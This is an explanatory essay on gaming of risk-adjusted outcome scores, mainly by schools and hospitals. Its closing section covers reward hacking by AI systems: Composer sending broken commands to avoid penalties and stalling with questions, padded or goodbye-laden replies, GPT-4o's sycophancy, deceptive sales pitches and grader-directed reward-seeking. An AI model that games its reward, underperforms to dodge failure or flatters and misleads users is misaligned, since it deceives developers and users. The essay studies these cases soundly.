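Shrinkage minimises squared error, which treats an error of a given size as equally bad wherever it occurs. Someone picking the best or worst tenth of providers cares instead about which side of the cutoff each provider is on. Gu and Koenker therefore examine ranking providers by the probability that their true quality is above the cutoff.

This gives the same order as the shrunken estimates if every score is equally precise, but it may not if precision differs. In the example with versions A and B, a version needs a true effect of at least +2.6 points to be in the top tenth. A has about a 26 percent chance of this and B about 1 percent, even though B has the higher shrunken estimate. A also has a 16 percent chance of being worse than average, while B has almost none. A developer choosing a version to release should therefore prefer B, but one looking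 for candidates for a longer test should prefer A.

No rule makes the selection reliable when the data are poor. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top tenth of providers when luck and true quality follow bell curves and vary equally. Even if the rule uses the exact distribution of true quality, the chance that a selected provider belongs in the top tenth may be no better than about even.

Ash and colleagues recommended a similar use of probabilities for penalties. Congress had told Medicare to penalise any hospital with more readmissions than expected. Under that rule, 11 readmissions against an expected 10 bring the same penalty as 110 against 100, although the excess in the first case could easily be chance. They proposed penalising a hospital only if the probability that its true ratio of actual to expected readmissions exceeds 1 is high enough, or making the penalty proportional to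 that probability. This would protect small hospitals from being penalised for bad luck, but it would also let more of the bad ones avoid penalties, because data on a few patients rarely provide strong evidence that a hospital is bad.

Shrunken estimates also vary less than true effects do, so counting the estimates that fall far below average finds too few failures. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 groups of users with 400 outcomes each, and the groups' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. About 23 groups are really more than 4 points below average, but probably at most one would have a shrunken estimate that low. The developer should instead calculate the probability that each group's true effect is more than 4 points below average. If the model is right, these probabilities add up to about 23, and the developer should look first at the groups with the highest probabilities.

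### The winner among many versions

Developers often test many versions and release the one with the best score. That score is usually too high, because the version probably won partly through luck. With the 20 versions described earlier, the best score would be about 6.0 points above average, but the true performance of that version would be only about 2.3 points above average. Even if all 20 versions were identical, the best score would be 4.7 points above average.

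Shrinkage corrects this, and no further adjustment is needed for having picked the winner. Multiplying 6.0 by the reliability of 0.39 gives 2.3. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of τ², though, and that estimate is poor when a developer has tested few versions. A second randomised test of the winner, using new outcomes, avoids this problem and takes far less work than retesting every version.

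Shrinkage does not correct for differences in who uses each version. Suppose the 20 versions also attract different users, which shifts their scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points (a variance of 12). Empirical Bayes counts this extra variance as real differences in quality, so it estimates τ² as 16 instead of 4. It then keeps 72 percent of each score, though the best estimate of quality would keep only 18 percent.

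In studies of teachers, raw scores would fail the test for forecast bias because of luck alone, even with no confounding. Shrinkage lets such scores pass, but it can't fix scores whose baseline leaves out something important. More data makes this problem worse, because as reliability approaches 1, shrinkage has almost no effect.

### Rare languages and small groups of users

A coding assistant may serve some people much worse than others, such as those who write their requests in a rare language. Suppose users as a whole keep 60 percent of its edits, and the true rates for different languages have a standard deviation of 4 points. In one rare language, users have kept 45 of 100 edits. The reliability of that figure is 0.39, so the shrunken estimate is 54 percent, and a 15-point shortfall appears as 6 points. If a dashboard raises an alarm only for shortfalls of 10 points or more, nobody will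 be alerted to investigate.

Shrinking the estimate for one language toward 60 percent is reasonably cautious, because 100 edits are weak evidence. But if users of 50 rare languages together keep 48 percent of edits, the shortfall is not due to chance, and shrinking each language's estimate hides it in all 50. The developer can detect it by comparing the combined predictions for all the small groups with their pooled outcomes, as George and colleagues did for small hospitals.

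Shrinking toward 48 percent would then give a better estimate. If the true rates among rare languages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate for this language becomes about 47 percent. As with hospitals, this assumes that a rare language gets poor service, though some will get good service. The assumption does less harm here because it mainly leads someone to check the language sooner. It would do real harm if the developer used the low estimate as a reason to stop offering the assistant in that language.

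Putting language into the baseline carries a different risk, which is that it can hide the assistant's failures. If users of a rare language discard more edits because the assistant misunderstands them, a baseline that includes language will predict the extra discards, and the failure will disappear from the residual. Two versions with the same weakness would both look fine. This does no harm when the developer only wants to know which version is better, since both have the same users. To find out which users the assistant serves badly, the developer needs the outcomes for each language before adjusting for language.

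Unlike a small hospital, a developer can also choose to collect more evidence, by running the assistant on several thousand test tasks in the rare language and checking the code automatically. These tests measure only what a program can check, but they could show that the assistant misreads requests long before enough users have discarded its edits to reveal the problem. The developer can then use the results to help set the shrinkage target for that language, instead of relying on an average dominated by English.

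## What happened when schools and hospitals were rewarded on adjusted outcomes

A provider whose income or reputation depends on an adjusted score can raise that score by doing better work, but also by changing the actual results, the expected results or the set of cases that count. Suppose a hospital performs 200 heart operations and six patients die, but the risk model predicted four deaths. The hospital could lower its count of two excess deaths in several ways without improving care.

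| Response | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Refuse ten patients who are sicker than their records show | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Record more illnesses for the same patients | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reclassify two patients who died, so they don't count | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Report one death as a survival | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ten refused patients and the two reclassified patients each had a recorded risk of 10 percent, but the true risk for each refused patient was 20 percent. Two other responses don't fit in the table. A school may hold back this year because a good result would raise next year's target, and any provider may neglect work that the score doesn't cover. Researchers have found each kind of response in schools or hospitals, though some of the schemes adjusted their scores only crudely or not at all.

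### Choosing the cases

New York began publishing hospitals' adjusted death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Surgeons complained that the figures would punish anyone who operated on very sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons had started to avoid these patients.

Researchers can't answer the question with data on bypass patients alone, because surgeons decide who gets a bypass. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed about 1.8 million Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. Hospitals admit nearly everyone who survives a heart attack long enough to reach them. The team measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the previous year, which a surgeon can't alter afterwards. They compared changes in the two states with changes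 elsewhere.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5 percent less ill by this measure, relative to bypass patients in other states. Heart-attack patients showed no similar decline in illness. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

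Sicker patients did worse. They had fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery with a balloon and are an alternative to bypass surgery, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from 9.4 percent. One set of estimates also showed their one-year mortality rising by 0.8 points, while another showed no significant change. The extra operations brought healthier patients only small benefits. But one-year mortality among patients who had a bypass fell by about 1 point, so the report cards would have looked successful to someone who considered only those patients.

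Surgeons have reason to avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. Dranove and colleagues point out that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals do much less to improve it. If a patient's risk of death is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), so one patient with a 20 percent risk adds about eight times as much variance to a surgeon's record as one with a 2 percent risk. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

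The report cards had benefits too. Teaching hospitals in the two states treated a growing share of the sickest heart-attack patients, which suggests that these patients were reaching more capable hospitals. According to MDedge, Jha and Epstein's study of New York found that 20 percent of surgeons in the worst-rated quarter stopped performing bypasses after a report card came out, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If the ratings were roughly right, patients who would have gone to those surgeons benefited.

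California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a more favourable study of Medicare patients, in which deaths after bypass surgery fell much faster in New York than the national decline of 19 percent, with no sign that patients had lost access to surgery. But the study's data end in 1992, and it measures success by the death rate among people who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues found a similar decline among bypass patients and attributed it to the selection of healthier patients. Their data cover at most the first four years, so they can't rule out larger benefits later. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence since 2000 and still finds both modest improvements in some outcomes and surgeons avoiding high-risk cases.

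### Raising the expected risk

Between 1989 and 1992, New York's actual death rate for bypass surgery fell by about a fifth, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, while the risk-adjusted rate fell by about two fifths, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. The adjusted rate fell further because the records hospitals sent to the state showed patients getting sicker. Dranove and colleagues used a measure that hospitals couldn't influence and found that older bypass patients were getting healthier. Both findings could be right, since they cover different patients and years, but the same pattern would appear if hospitals had started recording more of each patient's illnesses.

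British hospitals may have done something similar. *Using a National Representative Sample* reports that the share of deaths that hospitals recorded under palliative care rose drastically between 2006 and 2013, and treats the rise as a way of raising the number of expected deaths.

The best-studied case is Medicare's penalty for excess readmissions within 30 days, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress established it in 2010, and the payment cuts began in October 2012. Gupta (2020), in the appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the formula:

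penalty rate = Σ max(0, rₖ − 1) × bₖ / B

Here rₖ is the ratio of a hospital's readmissions to the expected number for condition k, bₖ is what Medicare pays the hospital for that condition, and B is everything Medicare pays it. Suppose heart failure accounts for 5 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments, and it has 110 readmissions against an expected 100. The penalty is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent of all its Medicare payments. If the hospital recorded enough extra illnesses to raise the expected number to 110, it would pay nothing.

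Readmission rates fell after the law passed, and fell most for the conditions it penalised. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Ibrahim and colleagues found that 63 percent of the reduction could be attributed to how hospitals coded diagnoses. A later study found a more ordinary explanation for this than widespread gaming.

In January 2011, Medicare's electronic claim form went from having room for only nine or ten diagnoses to having room for 25. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues examined about 7 million admissions for the three conditions for which Medicare first penalised readmissions. In November 2010, 81 percent of hospital claims listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed eleven or more. Patients' recorded risk therefore jumped, and risk-adjusted readmission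 rates fell, without any change in the patients or their care.

To remove this effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated every patient's risk from only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. After the law passed, the decline in readmissions sped up by 1.04 percentage points a year when all the diagnoses were used, but by 0.54 points when only nine were, so the new form explains 48 percent of the apparent improvement. They doubt that gaming explains it, partly because the program bases a patient's risk mainly on claims from the previous 12 months, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before the admission that counted.

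*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) supports this account with data on 48 million hospital stays. The number of recorded conditions per patient jumped by 18 percent in January 2011, and by almost exactly the same proportion for diagnoses that could bring penalties and those that couldn't. Hospitals trying to avoid penalties would have concentrated on the first group. The extra diagnoses also made readmissions slightly easier to predict, so they contained some real information. But when hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, recorded conditions rose for the targeted diagnoses and fell slightly for the others, so some selective coding is possible.

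A hospital gains from extra coding only if it codes more than other hospitals do. Medicare compares each hospital with the average, so if every hospital's patients look 10 percent sicker, the ranking stays much the same. But anyone who compares one year with another will see a false improvement.

Hospitals also have a more direct reason to record more illness, because Medicare pays more for sicker patients. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* compared the severity that hospitals coded between 2012 and 2016 with separate measures of how ill the patients were. A score based on patients' other illnesses rose in only 4 of 20 groups of related diagnoses, fell in 6 and didn't change in the other 10, so it did not keep pace with the severity that hospitals billed for.

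### Leaving cases out

Schools can raise their scores by keeping weak pupils out of the calculation. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, studied six large Florida counties before and after the state began to judge schools by a new test. Schools did not have to count the scores of many pupils with disabilities. After the change, schools became more likely to reclassify low-income and low-scoring pupils as disabled, especially in poor schools, which had the most to lose.

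In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), Figlio found a subtler method, which was to suspend low-scoring pupils for longer during testing. He compared the punishments in more than 40,000 incidents for which a Florida school had suspended two pupils. Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil a longer suspension on average all year round, but the gap grew during the weeks of testing, and only in grades that took the test. A general dislike of weak pupils would not explain that timing, and the seriousness of the offence is an unlikely explanation because both pupils were involved in the same incident.

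Florida was judging schools largely by how many pupils reached a given level, which gave them an incentive to exclude low-scoring pupils. A value-added model weakens this incentive, because a low-scoring pupil also has a low expected score. It also creates an incentive to exclude pupils who are likely to score below their own baseline, such as a child whose parents have just separated. Teachers may know about the separation, but the model usually doesn't account for it.

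Hospitals can also move patients out of a category. Until October 2015, Medicare's readmission figures for pneumonia left out patients whose main diagnosis was sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even if they also had pneumonia. Medicare then switched to a broader definition that includes some of these patients, as well as patients with pneumonia from inhaled food or fluid. *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019), which examines whether hospitals' choice of diagnosis explains the fall in readmissions, counted 2.3 million hospital stays between 2008 and 2015 under the narrow definition and 3.6 million under the broader one. For more than a third of the broader group, whether a stay counted therefore depended on which diagnosis the hospital put first.

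An outcome can also go uncounted. Medicare doesn't record a readmission if a patient returns to the emergency department and doctors treat her there or keep her under observation. The working-paper version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reports that hospitals became much less likely to admit returning patients when an admission could bring a penalty, but not when it couldn't. Some of these patients may not have needed to be admitted, but the paper also reports suggestive evidence that the change harmed patients.

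### Falsifying the results

The crudest way to raise scores is to change the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for classes that had both an unexpected rise in scores that reversed the next year and an implausible pattern of answers. For example, many pupils might give the same string of answers to consecutive questions, which can happen when a teacher fills in part of each answer sheet.

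The city then let Jacob and Levitt test the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that more than 100 classrooms retook the test under close supervision in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms where the method had identified likely cheating and held steady in the comparison classrooms. This is strong evidence that the original gains were false, and a supervised retest is a good check on other kinds of score inflation too.

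Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt warn especially about rules with a sharp cutoff. If a school avoids sanctions when 15 percent of its pupils reach the national average, the pupil who raises that share from 14.9 to 15 percent matters far more to the school than any other.

The best-known case came from Atlanta, where the district set test-score targets for its schools every year and put intense pressure on principals to meet them. State investigators looked for unusually large numbers of wrong answers erased and changed to right ones. In 2011 they reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and implicated 178 teachers and principals. A jury convicted 11 former district employees of racketeering in 2015.

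Chicago and Atlanta used targets based mainly on the level of pupils' scores, so neither case is direct evidence about value-added. But in a value-added system, cheating also lowers the rating of the pupils' next teacher. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher adds 10 false points to each pupil's score, and the model gives last year's score a weight of 0.8 when predicting this year's. Her value-added rises by 10 points. The following year, the predictions for the same children are 8 points too high, so an honest fifth-grade teacher appears 8 points worse than she is.

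### When a good year raises the next target

Genuine success can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a school works harder in fourth grade and raises its pupils' scores by 10 points. Their predicted fifth-grade scores then rise by 8 points. If half the gain fades, they score only 5 points higher, and the school loses 3 points of measured value-added that year. A school that expects this has a reason to do less in fourth grade. Economists call this a ratchet effect because each success raises the next target.

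A school that ends at fourth grade doesn't face this problem, because the higher target applies to whichever school the pupils attend next. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, compared schools that differed in this way to look for ratchet effects in North Carolina, where the state paid bonuses to schools whose pupils beat a target based on their earlier scores. Schools distorted their work less when they had fewer years left with their pupils, as expected under a ratchet effect. Macartney found that the distortion came mainly from changes in effort, and to a lesser extent from some schools moving teachers between grades.

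Ratchet effects involve no dishonesty, so an auditor checking test papers would find nothing wrong. They arise because the school can influence last year's score, which is the baseline's most useful control. The effect was probably modest. An early estimate suggests that lowering the targets to remove it would raise fifth-grade scores by about 0.05 of a standard deviation.

A target based on results from before a provider took over a case would remove the incentive to hold back. But older results predict current ones less well, so the baseline would be less accurate.

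### Neglecting what isn't tested

The multitask model predicts that rewarding one kind of work will draw effort from others, and evidence from Chicago supports this too. In 1996 the city began to hold pupils back and put schools on probation if reading and mathematics scores were too low. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the city's own test then rose sharply. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried few consequences, which suggests that much of their gain was specific to the city's test. Teachers also shifted attention away from science and social studies, which didn't count.

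Teachers can neglect some pupils as well as some subjects. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that when Chicago schools faced new rules about how many pupils had to pass, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A pupil far from passing can improve a great deal without raising the school's pass rate. A value-added score should reduce this problem because it gives a school equal credit for an extra point from any pupil.

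More effort can still produce real learning. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2018), in *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives*, found that the same North Carolina teachers had higher value-added when the state strengthened its incentives. They used the policy changes to separate each teacher's effort from her ability, and estimated that both raise pupils' scores in the current year and in later years, with ability having the larger effect. If the extra effort had gone only into coaching for the current year's test, the gains should have disappeared by the next year.

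The finding also gives some support to the American Statistical Association's concern that scores from years with weak incentives may be a poor guide once teachers' jobs depend on them.

### Did the readmission penalties help patients?

A scheme can succeed despite gaming if real improvements outweigh it. Estimates of the benefits of Medicare's readmission penalties range from substantial to almost nothing.

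Gupta's published study (2021) is among the most favourable. Gupta compares hospitals by their exposure to penalties under the rules, and concludes that hospitals' responses account for two thirds of the fall in readmissions. Gupta attributes about half of the decrease to better care and the rest to selective admission of returning patients. Deaths from heart attacks also fell. The new claim form reached nearly all hospitals at about the same time, so it should distort a comparison between hospitals less than one between years.

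Ody and colleagues are more sceptical. After they corrected for the claim form, readmissions still fell by 1.35 percentage points more over 30 months than the earlier trend predicted. But readmissions fell about as much, in proportion to their starting rates, for conditions and hospitals that faced no penalties. Either the program did nothing, or it improved care everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated. The second is a serious possibility, because hospitals might well have changed how they discharge all patients.

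Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) argue in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* that most earlier methods of studying the program were unsound. Their own method uses the shape of the penalty, which is zero for hospitals with fewer readmissions than expected and then rises steadily with each excess readmission. If penalties change behaviour, hospitals' later results should bend at the same point. They found little sign of such a bend. However, this kind of method mostly measures effects near the point where penalties start, so it would miss any improvement that hospitals made regardless of how close they were to that point.

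Ziedan and Kaestner also explain why the incentive may have been weak. They cite an estimate that only 11 percent of readmissions are preventable. Two thirds of readmissions occur more than a week after discharge, when much depends on the patient and other doctors. More than half of hospitals were penalized in every one of the first five years, and Ziedan and Kaestner estimate that only about a fifth faced much uncertainty about whether they would be. A hospital that expects a penalty whatever it does has less reason to spend money trying to avoid it.

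Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015) found that patient characteristics missing from Medicare's risk adjustment explained much of the difference between hospitals with high and low readmission rates. A baseline that omits such characteristics is unfair to hospitals with higher-risk patients and weakens the incentive to improve.

Penalties look more effective than they are because hospitals that had unusually bad results partly through bad luck tend to improve anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that hospitals with larger penalties in 2016 improved more by 2019, but that regression to the mean accounted for about a third of this relationship. Hospitals with no penalty at the start got 4 to 7 percent worse, as expected from the same effect.

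The evidence is less clear on whether the penalties caused deaths than on whether they saved money. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the evidence on heart failure as mixed, with one study reporting a slight rise in deaths after discharge. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that such deaths were already rising before the program and did not rise faster when it was announced or when penalties began. The program therefore probably did not cause deaths on the scale that some critics feared, though an average might not reveal harm to the returning patients whom hospitals turned away.

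Medicare's other main incentive for hospitals, Value-Based Purchasing, adjusts payments based on several quality measures. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* found that deaths from heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia did not change more at hospitals exposed to larger penalties over the program's first four years.

### Teacher evaluation in Washington and elsewhere

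The most favourable evidence on teachers comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009. Teachers rated ineffective lost their jobs at once, and those rated minimally effective lost them if they got the same rating the next year. Teachers rated highly effective received bonuses of up to $25,000, and a second such rating could bring a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

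Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers who scored just below each cutoff with those just above it. A difference of a few points is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and regression to the mean should affect both equally. The threat of dismissal raised the share of low-rated teachers who chose to leave by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation of teachers' scores, and teachers within reach of a permanent raise improved by 0.24. The threat had no clear effect after the first year's ratings, when a change of mayor made the system's future uncertain, but it did after the second.

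These gains are in the ratings that determined teachers' jobs and pay, so some of them could reflect teachers learning to please an observer. A later study of pupils' test scores, *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017), found that when low-rated teachers left, scores in the affected grades rose by about 0.21 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. These effects are large, and the mathematics gain is about 50% larger than the one Chetty and colleagues found for a teacher one standard deviation above average.

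Washington's results are mainly evidence about a demanding evaluation system with large consequences, in which value-added was one component. Fewer than one in five teachers taught a grade and subject in which the district could calculate an individual value-added score. For most of the others, about three quarters of the rating came from classroom observation, with five visits a year, two of them by experts from outside the school.

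Other places tried similar systems with less success. The Gates Foundation supported new evaluation, pay and staffing policies in three school districts and four groups of charter schools, at a total cost of about $575 million. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues at RAND, 2018) compared pupils in these schools with those in similar schools and found no dramatic improvement in test scores or graduation rates after six years. The new systems rated very few teachers as poor, so few teachers left because of a bad rating.

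*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) studied the teacher evaluation reforms that 44 states and Washington, D.C. adopted from 2009 onwards, often to qualify for federal money. States introduced the reforms in different years, so the study could compare states that had started with those that had not. The average effect on test scores was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 of a standard deviation.

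The weight on value-added does not separate the successes from the failures.

| Scheme | Weight on value-added or other adjusted outcomes | Weight on observation | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, tested subjects (early years) | 50% own pupils, 5% whole school | About 35% | Better ratings, and higher scores after weak teachers left |
| Washington, most other teachers | 5% whole school | About 75% | Better ratings |
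| Hillsborough County, Florida (a Gates site) | 40% | 60%, from principals and peers | None found across the Gates sites as a whole |
| State reforms | Varied | Varied | None on average |
| Medicare readmission penalties | 100% | None | Disputed |
| New York and Pennsylvania report cards | 100%, with no payments attached | None | Better matching of patients, but harm to the sickest |

Washington also differed in that its consequences were large, teachers came to find them credible, and the district could recruit better replacements for those who left. Such a system is difficult to copy. Bleiberg and colleagues suggest that the state reforms may have failed because of political opposition, a shortage of trained staff and the lack of higher pay to compensate teachers for less secure jobs. They also found little evidence that states with more rigorous systems did better, so Washington's success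 may owe more to local conditions than to the design of its system.

Among hospitals, penalties were more likely to work where better care could change the result. In Ziedan and Kaestner's study, hospitals that could not avoid a penalty had little to gain from improving, and a more complete baseline would have given them more to gain. Most of the other evidence on design is about limiting harm. Medicare's wider definition of pneumonia made it harder to move patients out of the count, Chicago's supervised retest exposed false gains, and Dranove and colleagues found the damage to sicker patients only because they followed everyone who might have needed an operation.

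## How AI systems exploit rewards based on outcomes

Training reinforces whatever behavior raises a language model's reward. A model can therefore end up with habits much like those of a school that suspends its weakest pupils during test week, even though the model has no salary or reputation to protect. Developers call this reward hacking. In the documented cases, models either changed which attempts counted or raised the recorded outcome without doing better work.

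### Composer's two ways of avoiding failure

Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned from live use. Composer sends commands to other programs, for example to read a file or run a test. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid command. In one exploit, Composer learned to send a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty.

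In policy-gradient training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, as if it had done exactly as well as expected. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a deleted edit earns 0, and the baseline is the average over all tasks, 0.55. On a hard task with a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt has an average advantage of 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35. A broken command that gets the attempt discarded has an advantage of zero, so training moves the model toward it. A task-specific baseline would be 0.20, so honest attempts would also average zero and this incentive would disappear. It would return whenever the model detected partway through a task that its chance of success was below the baseline.

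Florida's schools did something similar when they reclassified low-scoring pupils as disabled so that their scores wouldn't count. Cursor remedied the problem by counting broken commands as failures. Schools would find that harder to do, because they can't fairly give a zero to every child who misses a test.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This resembles surgeons declining very sick patients. Some questions are useful, just as some patients are better off without surgery, so a developer can't simply penalise every question.

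Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better by asking. At 60 percent the expected reward is +0.2, so it does better by editing. The incentive switches at 50 percent. Cursor's reward function had a quirk that kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the function, but they haven't published the new formula.

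The autocomplete model, Tab, can be right to suggest nothing because, as Cursor points out, even a model with perfect knowledge can't always tell what a programmer will do next. A programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer for a change needs it made, so Composer's reward has to penalize leaving a request undone.

Cursor tracked how often Composer made edits and found that it was avoiding risky ones. Looking only at finished edits would probably have hidden this, because avoiding risky edits raises the share that users keep. Dranove and colleagues used the same approach when they followed all heart-attack patients instead of only those who had surgery.

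### Goodbyes and padded code

When Meta trained its chatbot on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with the smaller weight on hearts and 2.8 percent with the larger. Han and colleagues also found that both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. In one conversation, the version with the larger weight answered each of several gibberish messages with a goodbye.

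Users often leave a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model apparently credited the goodbye with hearts that were due to the rest of the conversation. This is confounding, because satisfied users are more likely both to reach a friendly goodbye and to leave a heart. Comparing four replies to the same prompt doesn't remove the error, since the reward model that scores them learned it from the logs.

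Meta's main remedy was to keep the weight on hearts low. With the smaller weight, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, though the word was still almost three times as common as before. They suggest a reward that counts predicted hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness.

An early version of GitHub's Copilot assistant trained by reinforcement learning favoured long completions and padded them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The reward scored the code's quality, relevance and helpfulness, but GitHub doesn't say whether it used outcomes from live use.

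### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

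*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the update was one of several candidates OpenAI had compared in A/B tests. Users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. Complaints began at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

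The A/B test had worked as designed, and the update probably did raise approval. But flattery raises approval, and the test measured much the same thing as the new reward. Jacob could detect inflated scores in Chicago because pupils also took a state test with few consequences. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its testers' judgment, which it overruled. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

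### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes a model deceptive even when it is told to be truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated readers, each played by a language model with a different biography, chose between two messages. Training then made the models more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose.

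The table shows results for models that were also trained to predict the readers' comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percent. Another language model judged which messages misrepresented the facts.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
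| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches across 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. The clearest effect is in Qwen's posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49, although Llama's posts became more accurate.

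When El and Zou gave the simulated readers demographic profiles instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric again rose on average, but false claims in campaign statements did not. The study is therefore good evidence that training on approval can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't show that this always happens or how large the effect would be in a real market.

A better baseline would not have prevented the deception, because the comparison was already fair. The competing messages were about the same product and went to the same readers. The problem was that readers couldn't check the claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material, and an invented detail like this can help only if nobody handles the case. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people, who likewise judged only the text.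 They chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may know more about a product and penalise fabrication.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Saying goodbye too often is a narrow habit, but a model could instead learn a general strategy of working out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

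The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models different things about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then used double marks in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap towards the grader's preference would be 40 percentage points. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

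Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the gap changed comparatively little.

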